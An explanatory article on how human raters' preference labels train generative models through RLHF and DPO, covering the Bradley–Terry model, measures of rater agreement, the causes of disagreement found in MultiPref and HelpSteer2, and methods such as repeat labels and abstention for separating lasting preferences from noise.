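# Human rater disagreement in preference data: how group identity and user information are used in training generative models

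## How human comparisons train a generative model

Developers build a language model or an image generator in stages. In pretraining, the model learns from a very large body of text or pictures to produce more of the same kind. A pretrained language model continues a passage fluently but does not reliably answer questions, so developers next train it on examples of good answers. In preference tuning, the stage that follows, people called raters compare two outputs for the same request and record which one they prefer. Each recorded choice is a preference label. The developer then adjusts the model to produce more outputs like the chosen ones. The best-known version of preference tuning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

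Comparisons are useful for training generative models because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, and because, as Lambert (2025) argues in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. AI models now supply many of the labels in place of people, but Lambert adds that the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

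Raters often choose differently. What becomes of their disagreement depends on the details of the procedure.

### One comparison, step by step

Lambert illustrates style with a prompt from someone who has to give a presentation tomorrow and is panicking. The generative model being trained, called the policy when viewed as a probability distribution over outputs, produces two replies. Reply A warmly calls the reaction normal and suggests one practice run, then rest. Reply B briskly tells the person to practise the slides a few times, get some sleep and stop overthinking. Suppose the rater picks A.

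Some interfaces also ask raters how strongly they prefer one response to the other. Lambert describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale that doesn't allow ties. Developers usually reduce these ratings to "A over B" before training, so the training data doesn't distinguish a strong preference from a weak one.

The label then goes into the training data of a reward model, a second model that scores outputs. Developers typically make one by adding a small final layer to a language model so that it produces a single number. The reward model takes the prompt and one output as input, and training adjusts it to score the chosen output higher than the rejected one. After many thousands of comparisons, it can score outputs that no rater has seen.

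In the last step, the policy generates replies to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely. A penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point, the reference policy. Without the penalty, the policy would drift towards odd outputs that the reward model scores unreliably.

The standard form of this method comes from OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). About 40 hired contractors ranked four to nine outputs per prompt, which gave between six and 36 pairs for each ranking. The reward model's training set covered 33,000 prompts. Raters preferred the outputs of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the untuned GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

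### The Bradley–Terry model

To get from choices to scores, the developer needs an assumption about how the two relate. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model: the chance that a rater prefers A to B is the logistic function of A's score minus B's. Writing $r(x, y)$ for the score of output $y$ on prompt $x$,

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

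If outputs A and B have equal scores, a rater has a 50% chance of preferring A. If A scores 1.10 higher, then $e^{-1.10}$ is about 0.333, and $1/1.333$ is 0.75, so the chance is 75%. A gap of 2.20 gives 90%. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change these chances, because they depend only on the gap between scores.

Training picks the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. For a chosen output $y_c$ and a rejected output $y_r$, the loss is

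$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big),$$

averaged over all the comparisons. The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.29 when the chosen output leads by 1.10 and 1.39 when it trails by 1.10. The push that each label exerts on the gap equals one minus the probability the model already gave to that choice, so a surprising label pushes hardest.

When raters disagree, their split determines the gap between the two replies' scores. Suppose four raters judge the presentation replies, and three choose A while one chooses B. When A's score is 1.10 above B's, each of the three labels for A pushes the gap up with strength 0.25, and the single label for B pushes it down with strength 0.75. These forces balance, so the gap stays at 1.10.

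The policy does not reproduce that split. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the exact solution of the tuning problem:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for leaving it. With $\beta = 1$, a gap of 1.10 triples the odds of A against B. With $\beta = 0.1$ it multiplies them by $e^{11}$, or about 60,000. A policy that began by writing the two replies equally often would now write the warm one practically every time, although one rater in four wanted the other. Real training stops short of the exact solution, but it pulls in this direction.

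### Tuning without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method Rafailov and colleagues introduced, skips the separate reward model. They turned the formula above around. If every scoring rule has one best policy, then every policy implies a scoring rule, and the score of an output is $\beta$ times the logarithm of how much likelier the policy makes it than the reference policy does. A leftover term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from another. Putting these implied scores into the Bradley–Terry loss gives a loss on the policy $\pi_\theta$ itself:

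$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right).$$

Each DPO update makes the chosen output more likely and the rejected one less likely, with a larger step when the policy currently ranks the pair in the wrong order. In tests on sentiment, summarisation and dialogue with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as effective as the reinforcement learning it replaces. DPO is simpler to run but makes the same assumption about raters, because its loss still uses the Bradley–Terry model.

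### Image generators

Image generators go through the same process, with pictures in place of replies. Midjourney and most other popular services show a user several images for each request, and according to Lambert, the companies use the selections for tuning. *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain et al., 2023) presented an open dataset collected through a similar web application, in which a user writes a caption and picks one of two images, and a new image then replaces the rejected one.

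In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained a Bradley–Terry reward model on about 5 million votes from Arena, a public site where people compare the outputs of competing models. They then used reinforcement learning to tune the image generator FLUX.2-dev. The tuned version gained 69 Elo points in blind comparisons by Arena's users, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about 60% of the time against the original. The votes don't account for all of that gain, because the reward also included automatic checks on whether the picture matched the prompt. When they optimised for the preference score alone, the score kept rising while the pictures stopped improving and then got worse.

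DPO can also train image models. *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026) describes a version in which each example consists of a text prompt, a preferred image and a dispreferred one, and the model's training error on each image replaces the log-probabilities.

### What a training record keeps

The usual training record contains a prompt, a chosen completion and a rejected completion. Hugging Face's *Dataset formats and types*, a guide to the widely used training library TRL, gives the example of "The sky is", "blue" and "green". The library's tools for reward models and for DPO both accept this format. It has no field for the rater, which does no harm in an example like this one, where raters are likely to agree.

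A few datasets keep more. The table sets the usual record for the presentation example beside a fuller one, with an invented rater.

| Field | Usual record | Record that keeps the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Panicking about a presentation tomorrow | The same |
| Chosen output | The warm reply | The same |
| Rejected output | The brisk reply | The same |
| Rater identifier | None | Rater 0417 |
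| Group fields | None | Woman, 25–34, born in Kenya, lives in the UK |
| Past choices | None | 45 earlier ratings, with their prompts and outputs |
| Written profile | None | "I value patience. An AI should reassure before it advises." |

The fuller record is modelled on *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* by Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024). They recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries and gave each a pseudonymous identifier. Before talking to any model, participants completed a survey on characteristics such as age, gender, education, ethnicity and religion, described their values in their own words, and wrote a short statement of how an AI system should behave. They then talked with 21 language models and rated the replies on a sliding scale, about 46 replies per person. These ratings can be converted into pairs for Bradley–Terry training, but the conversion cannot be reversed.

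These fields hold two kinds of information. Group identity is a category the rater belongs to, such as gender, country, political leaning or expert status. User information is specific to one person, such as an identifier, past choices or a written profile. An identifier alone is useful because it lets a researcher gather one person's choices from across the dataset. Pick-a-Pic keeps identifiers, and *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) used them to select the 631 users with the most comparisons and to test predictions of each user's choices on 50 held-out pairs. *PRISM-X* (2026), a set of experiments on tuning models to individual people, relies on PRISM and notes that few other datasets have the features this work needs.

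### The assumption of one shared scale

Pooled training uses all the raters' labels without recording who gave each one. This makes sense if all raters judge quality by the same standard and differ only by random error. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, call this the preference homogeneity assumption. They point out that classic work on choice models with such random error described an individual's choices, whereas RLHF and DPO fit a single model of this kind to a whole population.

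Suppose two rater pools both choose the warm reply 75% of the time. In one pool, every rater finds the choice close and would pick the warm reply three times out of four. In the other, three quarters of the raters would always pick it and one quarter never would. The two pools produce the same three-field records, and therefore the same reward model. The difference is large for the people who use the tuned model, because in the second case a quarter of them keep getting the reply they like less.

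Shirali and colleagues also prove that one Bradley–Terry model cannot in general represent a mixture of several. Suppose half the raters score three outputs 4, 2 and 0, while the other half are indifferent among them. The pool then prefers the first output to the second 69% of the time, and the second to the third 69% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model that fits both rates must predict that the pool prefers the first to the third 83% of the time, but the true rate is 74%. More data of the same kind will not close that gap, because no single Bradley–Terry model can fit all three rates.

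The assumption is reasonable for some tasks. *Position*, a paper by Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) on whether RLHF labels reflect real preferences, lists the conditions: raters share an understanding of what they are judging, hold stable views about it, and have an interface that records those views without distortion. Many comparisons between a clearly good and a clearly bad answer plausibly meet these conditions. In other cases, the assumption is hard to check. Ouyang and colleagues report that their raters agreed about 73% of the time, but most comparisons had only one rater because of cost, so for most comparisons the training data could not show whether raters disagreed. Lambert
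 considers it still an open question for the field whether to treat disagreement as noise or as a signal.

### Two raters with good reasons

A second rater given the same presentation prompt may choose a different reply. The first rater freezes in front of audiences, and she chose the warm reply because she knows that advice does not register until the panic has eased. The second gives talks every week, and he chooses the brisk reply because a short list of things to do steadies him the night before, while sympathy only makes him think there is something to worry about. Bista (2026) remarks in *Reinforcement Learning* that two reasonable raters may disagree, as these two do. They may also have read the instructions differently. Ghafouri and colleagues observe that "helpful" can mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third.

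Suppose two raters disagree about which of two replies is better, and each record contains only the prompt, the chosen reply and the rejected reply. Their labels are then opposites, and the loss is lowest when the reward model gives both replies the same score. The result would be the same if both raters had chosen at random. The reward model therefore does not steer the policy towards either reply, and it provides no information about which person would prefer which.

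The developer has to decide:

- whether to treat the split as error or as lasting disagreement, which would recur if the same people judged again, and how many extra labels to buy in order to find out;
- whom to recruit as raters, and whether some of them should count for more on some prompts, as Ouyang and colleagues suggest for text that disproportionately affects a minority group;
- which rule should turn conflicting labels into one score, given that Shirali and colleagues show DPO ranking outputs by Borda count (an output's average chance of winning against the alternatives in the data), and other rules can rank them differently;
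- whether to keep a single score at all, or to train a reward model that predicts a range of scores;
- whether to give the model the rater's group identity or user information, for instance as a user embedding, a learned vector that stands for one rater, so that different people can receive different replies;
- whose choices to test the finished reward model against.

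## How often raters disagree, and about what

Published disagreement rates range from about 5%, among researchers who had discussed the comparisons, to 62%, between researchers and hired raters picking the best of four outputs. Much of that range comes from differences in the raters and tasks, but the rate also depends on what researchers count as a disagreement.

### Measuring agreement

The raw disagreement rate is the share of comparisons on which two raters give different labels. Suppose two raters judge the same ten pairs of outputs, and each may choose A, choose B or call a tie. The table shows how many pairs got each combination of labels.

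| | Rater 2 chose A | Rater 2 called a tie | Rater 2 chose B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 chose A | 4 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Rater 1 called a tie | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Rater 1 chose B | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 5 | 2 | 3 | 10 |

The raters agree on 4 + 1 + 2 = 7 of the 10 pairs, or 70%, and disagree on the other 30%.

Some of those matches could be luck. Both raters chose A on half the pairs, B on 30% and a tie on 20%. Two people who handed out labels at those rates without looking at the outputs would still match on $0.5^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.2^2 = 38\%$ of pairs. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With $p_o$ for the observed agreement and $p_e$ for the agreement expected by chance,

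$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.70 - 0.38}{1 - 0.38} \approx 0.52.$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The two raters were about halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

Plain kappa treats all mismatches alike, although choosing A when someone else chose B is a bigger disagreement than choosing A when they called a tie. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for smaller disagreements. Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro (2026), in *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, count a tie against a decisive choice as half a match, which would raise the kappa in the example to 0.57. With quadratic weights, the penalty grows with the square of the distance between two labels, so a tie against a decisive choice is penalized a quarter as much as a reversal. The kappa for the same ten pairs is then 0.61.

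Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the average disagreement between labels on the same item and $D_e$ is the average to expect if the labels were shuffled across items. It works with any number of raters, and it tolerates gaps where some raters skipped some items. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) gives both kinds of figure for a very subjective task, picking the more persuasive of two arguments. Raters agreed 56.0% of the time, and alpha was 0.118. Coin flips would have produced 50% agreement.

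The share of disputed pairs also depends on the number of raters if a single dissenter is enough to make a pair count as disputed. If each rater independently has an 85% chance of choosing response A, two raters will split on about 26% of pairs and four will split on about 48%, with no change in anyone's preferences.

### MultiPref and HelpSteer2

Most public preference datasets have only one rater per pair or combine several raters' labels before release. For *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) worked with the creators of two datasets to release the individual labels, then counted how often raters disagreed.

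MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of outputs with four raters each, two of them experts with a graduate degree in a relevant field. The raters compared the two outputs directly, choosing one or calling a tie, and marked each preference as significant or slight. NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, including those with high disagreement. Three to five raters scored each output for helpfulness on a five-point scale. Zhang and colleagues converted those scores into preferences, treating equal scores as a tie, a one-point gap as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one.

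"Diverging Preferences: When Do Annotators Disagree and Do Models Know?" defines diverging preferences as cases where raters disagreed about which output was better, excluding pairs on which every label was a tie or a slight preference. By that definition, preferences diverged on about 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. Agreement between raters, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, both closer to chance (0) than to perfect agreement (1).

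The two projects used different prompts and questioned raters in different ways. Either difference could produce a gap this large, so the gap is not good evidence that NVIDIA's raters were more like-minded.

Zhang and colleagues also applied a stricter criterion, which requires some raters to significantly prefer one output while others significantly prefer the other. In their held-out test examples, 74 of 500 MultiPref pairs (about 15%) and 69 of 576 HelpSteer2 pairs (about 12%) met it. These were fewer than half of the diverging pairs. Clear consensus, meaning a majority choice that nobody rejected, occurred on only 127 of the 500 MultiPref pairs.

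### Ten causes of disagreement

Zhang and colleagues read 100 randomly chosen diverging pairs from each dataset to find out what the raters disagreed about, and developed a list of ten causes in four classes. One pair can have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task underspecification | The prompt has more than one valid reading | 20% | 22% |
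| Response style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying against refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | One refusal against another | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Hallucinations, degenerate outputs and other errors | 14% | 24% |

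The prompt "Pretend you are a postgresql server," for example, is underspecified. One output describes itself as a robust, scalable database server. The other prints a database command prompt and waits for input. Both do what the user asked, but under different readings of "pretend".

Verbosity is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. When asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one model wrote 356 words on factors to consider, and the other wrote 53 words saying that it depends on the person. Researchers already knew that raters prefer longer answers on average. Zhang and colleagues add that individuals often differ on how much detail they want, which an average would hide.

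In one example from the refusal class, the prompt asks what concepts would suit a video game about overthrowing the US government. One output declines, and the other calls the question fascinating and starts to answer it. In an example from the error class, the prompt asks about finding a generator of a multiplicative group, a problem in number theory. One output offers Pollard's rho algorithm and the other offers the sieve of Eratosthenes, but neither finds generators. A rater may not notice the errors, and one who does has to decide which answer is less bad.

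Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from raters' individual preferences, and they estimate that factors such as verbosity, complexity or an ambiguous prompt influence more than 75% of disagreements. If they are right, this is a problem for training on pooled preferences. They also found that standard reward models favour one output about as strongly when raters disagree as when they agree.

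To check the coding, three of the researchers coded 50 new pairs from each dataset. Their agreement was moderate. Kappa, which required an exact match on the full set of causes, was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. Krippendorff's alpha, which gave partial credit for overlapping sets, was 0.68 and 0.62. In a sample of only 100 pairs, a share of 38% has a margin of error of almost ten percentage points either way, so the data are not enough to conclude that verbosity matters more in HelpSteer2 than in MultiPref. The difference in safety refusals, 16% in MultiPref and none in HelpSteer2, is too large to be due to chance. It probably reflects the prompts, since MultiPref includes some from an Anthropic dataset about harmful requests, while HelpSteer2 consists mostly of conversations that ChatGPT users chose to share.

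A more serious limitation is that the list has no category for a rater who was tired, skimmed the text or clicked the wrong button. The error class covers only faults in the outputs and how raters weigh them. When one output is seven times as long as the other, a careless label for the shorter one can't be told apart from a preference for brevity. The coding is therefore good evidence that raters had reasonable grounds to disagree, but it can't show that the same people would disagree again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten raters who repeated their judgements after three days preferred the same output both times in only 68.0% of 75 comparisons.

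Asking people for their reasons would avoid some of the guesswork. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI dataset, pairs contested prompts with crowdsourced written criteria, so readers can see which output people preferred and why.

### Ties and slight preferences

In the ten-pair example, leaving out the three pairs that someone called a tie raises agreement from 70% to 86%, and kappa from 0.52 to 0.70. The same happens with real votes. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) used 58 raters, mostly graduate students, to compare answers from six models. On the first turn of each conversation, raters agreed with each other 63% of the time with ties included and 81% of the time without them. Random judges would agree 33% and 50% of the time, so agreement is still higher without ties after allowing for chance, but by less than the difference between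 the raw figures.

Casu and colleagues found much the same in 2026. Five raters judged 120 pairs of answers, and their agreement had an alpha of 0.47. In 63% of the disagreements between two raters, one called a tie and the other picked a side. When both picked a side, kappa averaged 0.68. These figures slightly overstate agreement in the original group, because Casu and colleagues had dropped a sixth rater who agreed less with the others.

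When one rater marks a tie and another picks a reply, that counts as disagreement if the aim is to estimate how consistently people apply a set of instructions. It matters much less if the concern is users getting replies they dislike, since a person who finds two replies equally good loses nothing whichever one the policy favours. Ties are too common to ignore, however. *ResponseRank* (2025) reports that they make up 26% of the labels in a length-filtered version of MultiPref.

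### Scores, forced choices and acceptability

NVIDIA's raters also compared the HelpSteer2 outputs directly. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes a scale with six degrees of preference and no tie option, designed to discourage neutral answers. When two outputs had the same helpfulness score, raters consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. The five-point helpfulness scale is too coarse to register many of the preferences people hold, and its ties hide both agreement and disagreement about those pairs.

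Forcing raters to choose can make them appear to disagree when they see little difference between the outputs. In 22% of the pairs, the preferences averaged roughly zero because raters favored different outputs, as when two slightly preferred the first and one slightly preferred the second. Some of these raters would presumably have called a tie if they could.

In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysian participants to judge whether each of three outputs was acceptable, rather than compare them. Three participants judged the outputs for each prompt. The paper uses the date of Malaysia's independence to illustrate how a question can have more than one acceptable answer, since 1957 is right for the Federation of Malaya and 1963 for the formation of Malaysia. On 85 of 107 prompts (79%), a majority found at least two of the three outputs acceptable. If people had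 to pick a single best answer to such prompts, they could easily disagree while still finding each other's choices acceptable.

The 79% largely reflects how readily participants accepted outputs. They accepted 65% of all outputs, and if they had done so at random, about 80% of prompts would have passed the same test. The figure therefore gives little support to the idea that participants converged on particular alternatives, although the finding that people often accept more than one answer still holds.

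Agreement also depends on what raters are asked. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), raters agreed 69.0% of the time on which output was more helpful and 66.5% of the time on safety, but only 61.7% of the time when they had to give one overall preference. To give an overall preference, each rater has to decide how to weigh helpfulness against safety, which is another source of disagreement.

### Agreement after cleaning

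Some recent datasets have much higher kappas. In *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), the weighted kappa for helpfulness was initially 0.465. It rose to 0.706 after the researchers and their contractor clarified the instructions, removed raters who often disagreed with others and kept only the three closest labels for each output. It rose to 0.791 after they dropped pairs on which the remaining scores differed by more than two points. Together, these steps excluded about half of all the labels.

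For the direct comparisons in HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.489 before filtering. Keeping the three most similar labels and dropping pairs with a wide spread raised kappa to 0.843, and removing pairs with near-zero averages raised it to 0.878. Their successor dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), has over 40,000 pairs and more than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions, with a reported kappa of 0.890 after filtering.

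These numbers describe only the labels kept after filtering. Picking the three most similar labels out of five would raise agreement even among raters who answered at random. Filtering may well remove careless work, and NVIDIA's reward models performed well on benchmarks after it. But it also removes pairs on which people have firm, opposing preferences, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge in the HelpSteer2 work that some differences come from subjectivity rather than misunderstanding. The agreement score before filtering, 0.489, is therefore more informative about how often people disagree than the 0.878 measured afterward.

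### Early laboratory figures

The laboratories that developed preference tuning reported raw agreement, usually in a sentence or two. In OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time when choosing the best of four outputs. Hired raters matched the researchers 38% of the time on a sentiment task and 46% on summaries. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reported 73% agreement between researchers on choices between two summaries, excluding cases where someone was indifferent. Guessing would produce 25% agreement with four options and 50% with two. After correcting for this, agreement between researchers was almost the same in both papers, at 0.47 in 2019 and 0.46 in 2020.

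For InstructGPT in 2022, Ouyang and colleagues found that raters who had taken a screening test agreed with each other 73% of the time, while a separate group who had not taken it agreed 77% of the time. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that Anthropic's researchers agreed with their hired raters about 63% of the time, which it calls poor. The researchers had deliberately let raters use their own intuitions about what counts as helpful.

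In the 2020 summarisation work, agreement also depended on which summaries were being compared. Researchers agreed about 80% of the time on the easiest comparisons, between an early model's summary and a human-written one, and about 65% of the time on the hardest, between two summaries from the same tuned policy. When they discussed the comparisons, agreement rose to about 95%, so discussion could settle many of the disagreements. Raters who work alone can't settle them this way, and developers who collect labels on their latest policy's own outputs are using the harder kind of pair.

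## Collecting labels that separate lasting differences from noise

Suppose 100 raters compare the warm and brisk replies to the person panicking about a presentation, and each reply gets 50 votes. The raters may have been careless and chosen almost at random. They may belong to two groups, one that would always choose the warm reply and one that would always choose the brisk one. Or they may like both replies equally and have picked one only because the interface required a choice.

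The developer's next step depends on which explanation is true. If raters were careless, the developer should give them better instructions or replace them. If they fall into two camps with different preferences, each camp needs a different reply, because any single reply would give half the people the one they like less. If nobody has a preference, the developer can ignore the split. Developers can't tell which explanation is right by reading disputed pairs, as Zhang and colleagues did, so they need a different kind of label.

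### What anonymous forced choices leave out

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, worked out which labels would distinguish the three explanations. In their model, a rater who sees a given pair has fixed chances of preferring A, preferring B or having no preference. Let $m$ be the chance of preferring A minus the chance of preferring B. It ranges from $1$ for a rater who always prefers A to $-1$ for one who always prefers B. A rater who chooses between A and B by coin flip has $m = 0$, and so does one who never has a preference.

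Three numbers then describe the whole rater pool:

- $\mu$, the average preference, is the mean of $m$ across raters.
- $\tau$, the lasting component of disagreement, is the variance of $m$ across raters.
- $\alpha$ is the share of judgements in which the rater has no preference.

In most preference datasets, raters must choose A or B, and the labels aren't linked to individual raters. Saravanan and colleagues assume that raters with no preference pick at random, so the share of labels for A is $(1+\mu)/2$. That formula doesn't include $\tau$ or $\alpha$, so a developer can't estimate them from such labels, however many there are.

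The range of possibilities is wide. If 70% of labels favour A, then $\mu = 0.4$. Perhaps every rater picks A 70% of the time, which makes $\tau$ zero. Perhaps 70% of raters always pick A and the rest always pick B, which makes $\tau$ 0.84. Or perhaps 40% of raters always prefer A and the other 60% have no preference and split evenly. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the exact limits are

$$\alpha \le 1 - |\mu|, \qquad \tau \le 1 - \alpha - \mu^2,$$

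and that every combination inside them is possible. Only unanimous labels remove the ambiguity. They also prove that any test for telling two such pools apart from these labels alone will be wrong at least half the time for one of the pools.

The developer can get the missing information by showing some raters the same pair twice and by letting raters abstain. The table shows the results to expect when the votes split evenly.

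| Explanation for the even split | Two different raters disagree | One rater, asked twice, disagrees with themselves | Raters who abstain if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every rater flips a coin | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two settled camps | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Asking raters to judge the same pair of responses more than once identifies two groups with stable, opposing preferences. It doesn't separate raters who have no preference from careless ones, because both contradict themselves equally often. Letting raters abstain identifies those with no preference, but the remaining disagreement could still come from either opposing preferences or carelessness. Developers who want to distinguish all three need both repeated judgments and an option to abstain.

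### The repeat-label rule

Repeat labels can also be used to measure the size of the lasting component. In the derivation, a choice of A counts as $+1$ and a choice of B as $-1$. The product of two labels is then $+1$ when they match and $-1$ when they differ, so the chance that they differ is $(1 - \text{average product})/2$.

For labels from two raters drawn at random, the average product is $\mu^2$. For two labels from one rater it is that rater's $m^2$. Averaged over all raters, this is $\mu^2 + \tau$, because a variance equals the average square minus the square of the average. Therefore

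$$D_{\text{different}} = \frac{1-\mu^2}{2}, \qquad D_{\text{same}} = \frac{1-\mu^2-\tau}{2}, \qquad D_{\text{different}} - D_{\text{same}} = \frac{\tau}{2}.$$

The rate at which raters disagree with each other, minus the rate at which they disagree with themselves, is half the lasting component.

Suppose different raters disagree on a pair 50% of the time, and raters who see it twice contradict themselves 10% of the time. The difference between these rates is 0.40, so the lasting component is 0.8. Two equally sized groups with opposite preferences would produce these rates if their members chose their favourite about 95% of the time. If raters instead contradict themselves 48% of the time, the difference is 0.02 and the lasting component is 0.04. The same two groups would produce these rates if their members chose their favourite 60% of the time.

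The size of the lasting component affects how much user information can help a model. A model given each rater's camp could predict 95% of choices if the lasting component were 0.8, but only 60% if it were 0.04, compared with 50% by guessing.

The lasting component can reach 1 only when votes split evenly, and its maximum for a 75–25 split is 0.75. Dividing the component by its maximum for the given split gives the share of disagreement that lasts, which equals $1 - D_{\text{same}}/D_{\text{different}}$. In both of the earlier pools that chose the warm reply 75% of the time, two different raters disagree on 37.5% of occasions. In the pool where every rater finds the choice close, raters contradict themselves equally often, so none of the disagreement lasts. All of it lasts in the pool where every rater has a fixed opinion, because those raters never contradict themselves.

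Few studies have published repeat labels, but those available suggest that the lasting component is often well below its maximum. The raters in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reversed 32% of their choices. Even if different raters had disagreed half the time on those comparisons, the average lasting component would have been about 0.36. This estimate is rough because it comes from only ten raters.

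### Letting raters abstain

With an abstain option, the share of raters who use it estimates $\alpha$, and the share choosing A minus the share choosing B estimates $\mu$. Saravanan and colleagues point out that a single button still combines different reasons for abstaining. A rater may find two outputs equally good, be unable to compare them, or refuse to judge. Separate buttons would distinguish these reasons.

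Another approach is to ask about each output separately, as Chua and colleagues did. Their participants could accept all three outputs or none, and gave a short written reason each time. Unlike a forced choice, this shows whether people object to an output, but it doesn't show which of two acceptable outputs they prefer.

Leaving out the abstain option can also distort the average preference, because people with no preference may not pick at random. Suppose 40% of raters have no preference on a pair, and 80% of those raters click the left output. If everyone else splits evenly, the left output gets 62% of the votes. Randomizing the positions for each rater removes this bias, but it doesn't help if undecided raters tend to pick the longer output. Saravanan and colleagues show that when the direction of such a bias is unknown, a developer can't recover even $\mu$ from forced choices.

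### Assumptions and costs

The repeat-label rule assumes that only a rater's preference links their first and second answers. Raters who remember their first answer break this assumption. Suppose careless raters choose at random, with even odds, but remember and repeat their first answer half the time. They would contradict themselves 25% of the time instead of 50%, and the rule would give a lasting component of 0.5 when the true value is zero.

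Ghafouri and colleagues recommend placing at least 20 other items between the two showings of the same item and, where possible, saving the repeat for another session. But a longer wait gives people more time to change their minds, and if they do, the difference between their answers counts as noise even though both preferences were real.

A lasting difference between raters may also come from how they read the instructions rather than from what they value. One rater may always read "helpful" as "short" while another always reads it as "thorough", and both will be consistent. Saravanan and colleagues state that their lasting component includes stable misunderstandings like these. Better instructions might remove such misunderstandings but shouldn't remove differences in taste.

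So far Saravanan and colleagues have tested the method only on synthetic data. They created three kinds of pair, for which the right action was to average out noise, personalise, or ask for more information. All three kinds had the same pattern of forced choices. The simulation supplied 512 anonymous labels per pair and between 2 and 64 repeats and abstention-enabled labels. A rule that used only the anonymous labels did little better than chance. Adding repeats let it identify the pairs that called for personalising, and adding abstentions let it identify those that called for more information. It identified all three kinds reliably only when it had both. The simulated raters were designed to fit the model's assumptions, so these results confirm the mathematics but are not evidence about how people behave.

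To estimate a lasting component of 0.8 for a single pair to within about 0.1, a developer would need roughly 140 people to judge that pair twice each. The rule also holds for averages, so a developer can instead repeat a few labels on each of many pairs and estimate the average lasting component of the whole dataset, provided that different raters also judge those pairs.

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, which adds modestly to the cost. In their example, 10,000 labels at 50 cents each cost $5,000, and repeating 5% of them adds $250. They recommend 15 to 20 repeats per rater for judging individual consistency. That is enough to spot someone who answers at random, but not to rank careful raters against one another, because with 20 repeats the estimate for a person who is consistent 80% of the time has a standard error of nine percentage points.

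### Four kinds of response

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should check whether raters have preferences at all before deciding how to combine those preferences. They draw on decades of survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question again months later. They seemed to have answered without having an opinion.

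The paper sorts responses into four types. Its examples come from PRISM, where some raters happened to score the same reply to the same prompt more than once, on a scale of 1 to 100.

| Type | What happens | Example from one rater | Suggested treatment | Share of 44 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no opinion but answers anyway | A polite reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight | 57% |
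| Constructed preference | The rater forms a view on the spot from whatever comes to mind | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | Ask a better question and interpret the answer cautiously | 32% |
| Measurement artefact | The rater misreads the output or the task | A reply that merely repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 | Fix the interface or screen raters | 9% |
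| Genuine preference | The rater has a real attitude, possibly not yet firm | A reply agreeing with a political statement about insurrection scored 63 and 85 | Train on it | 2% |

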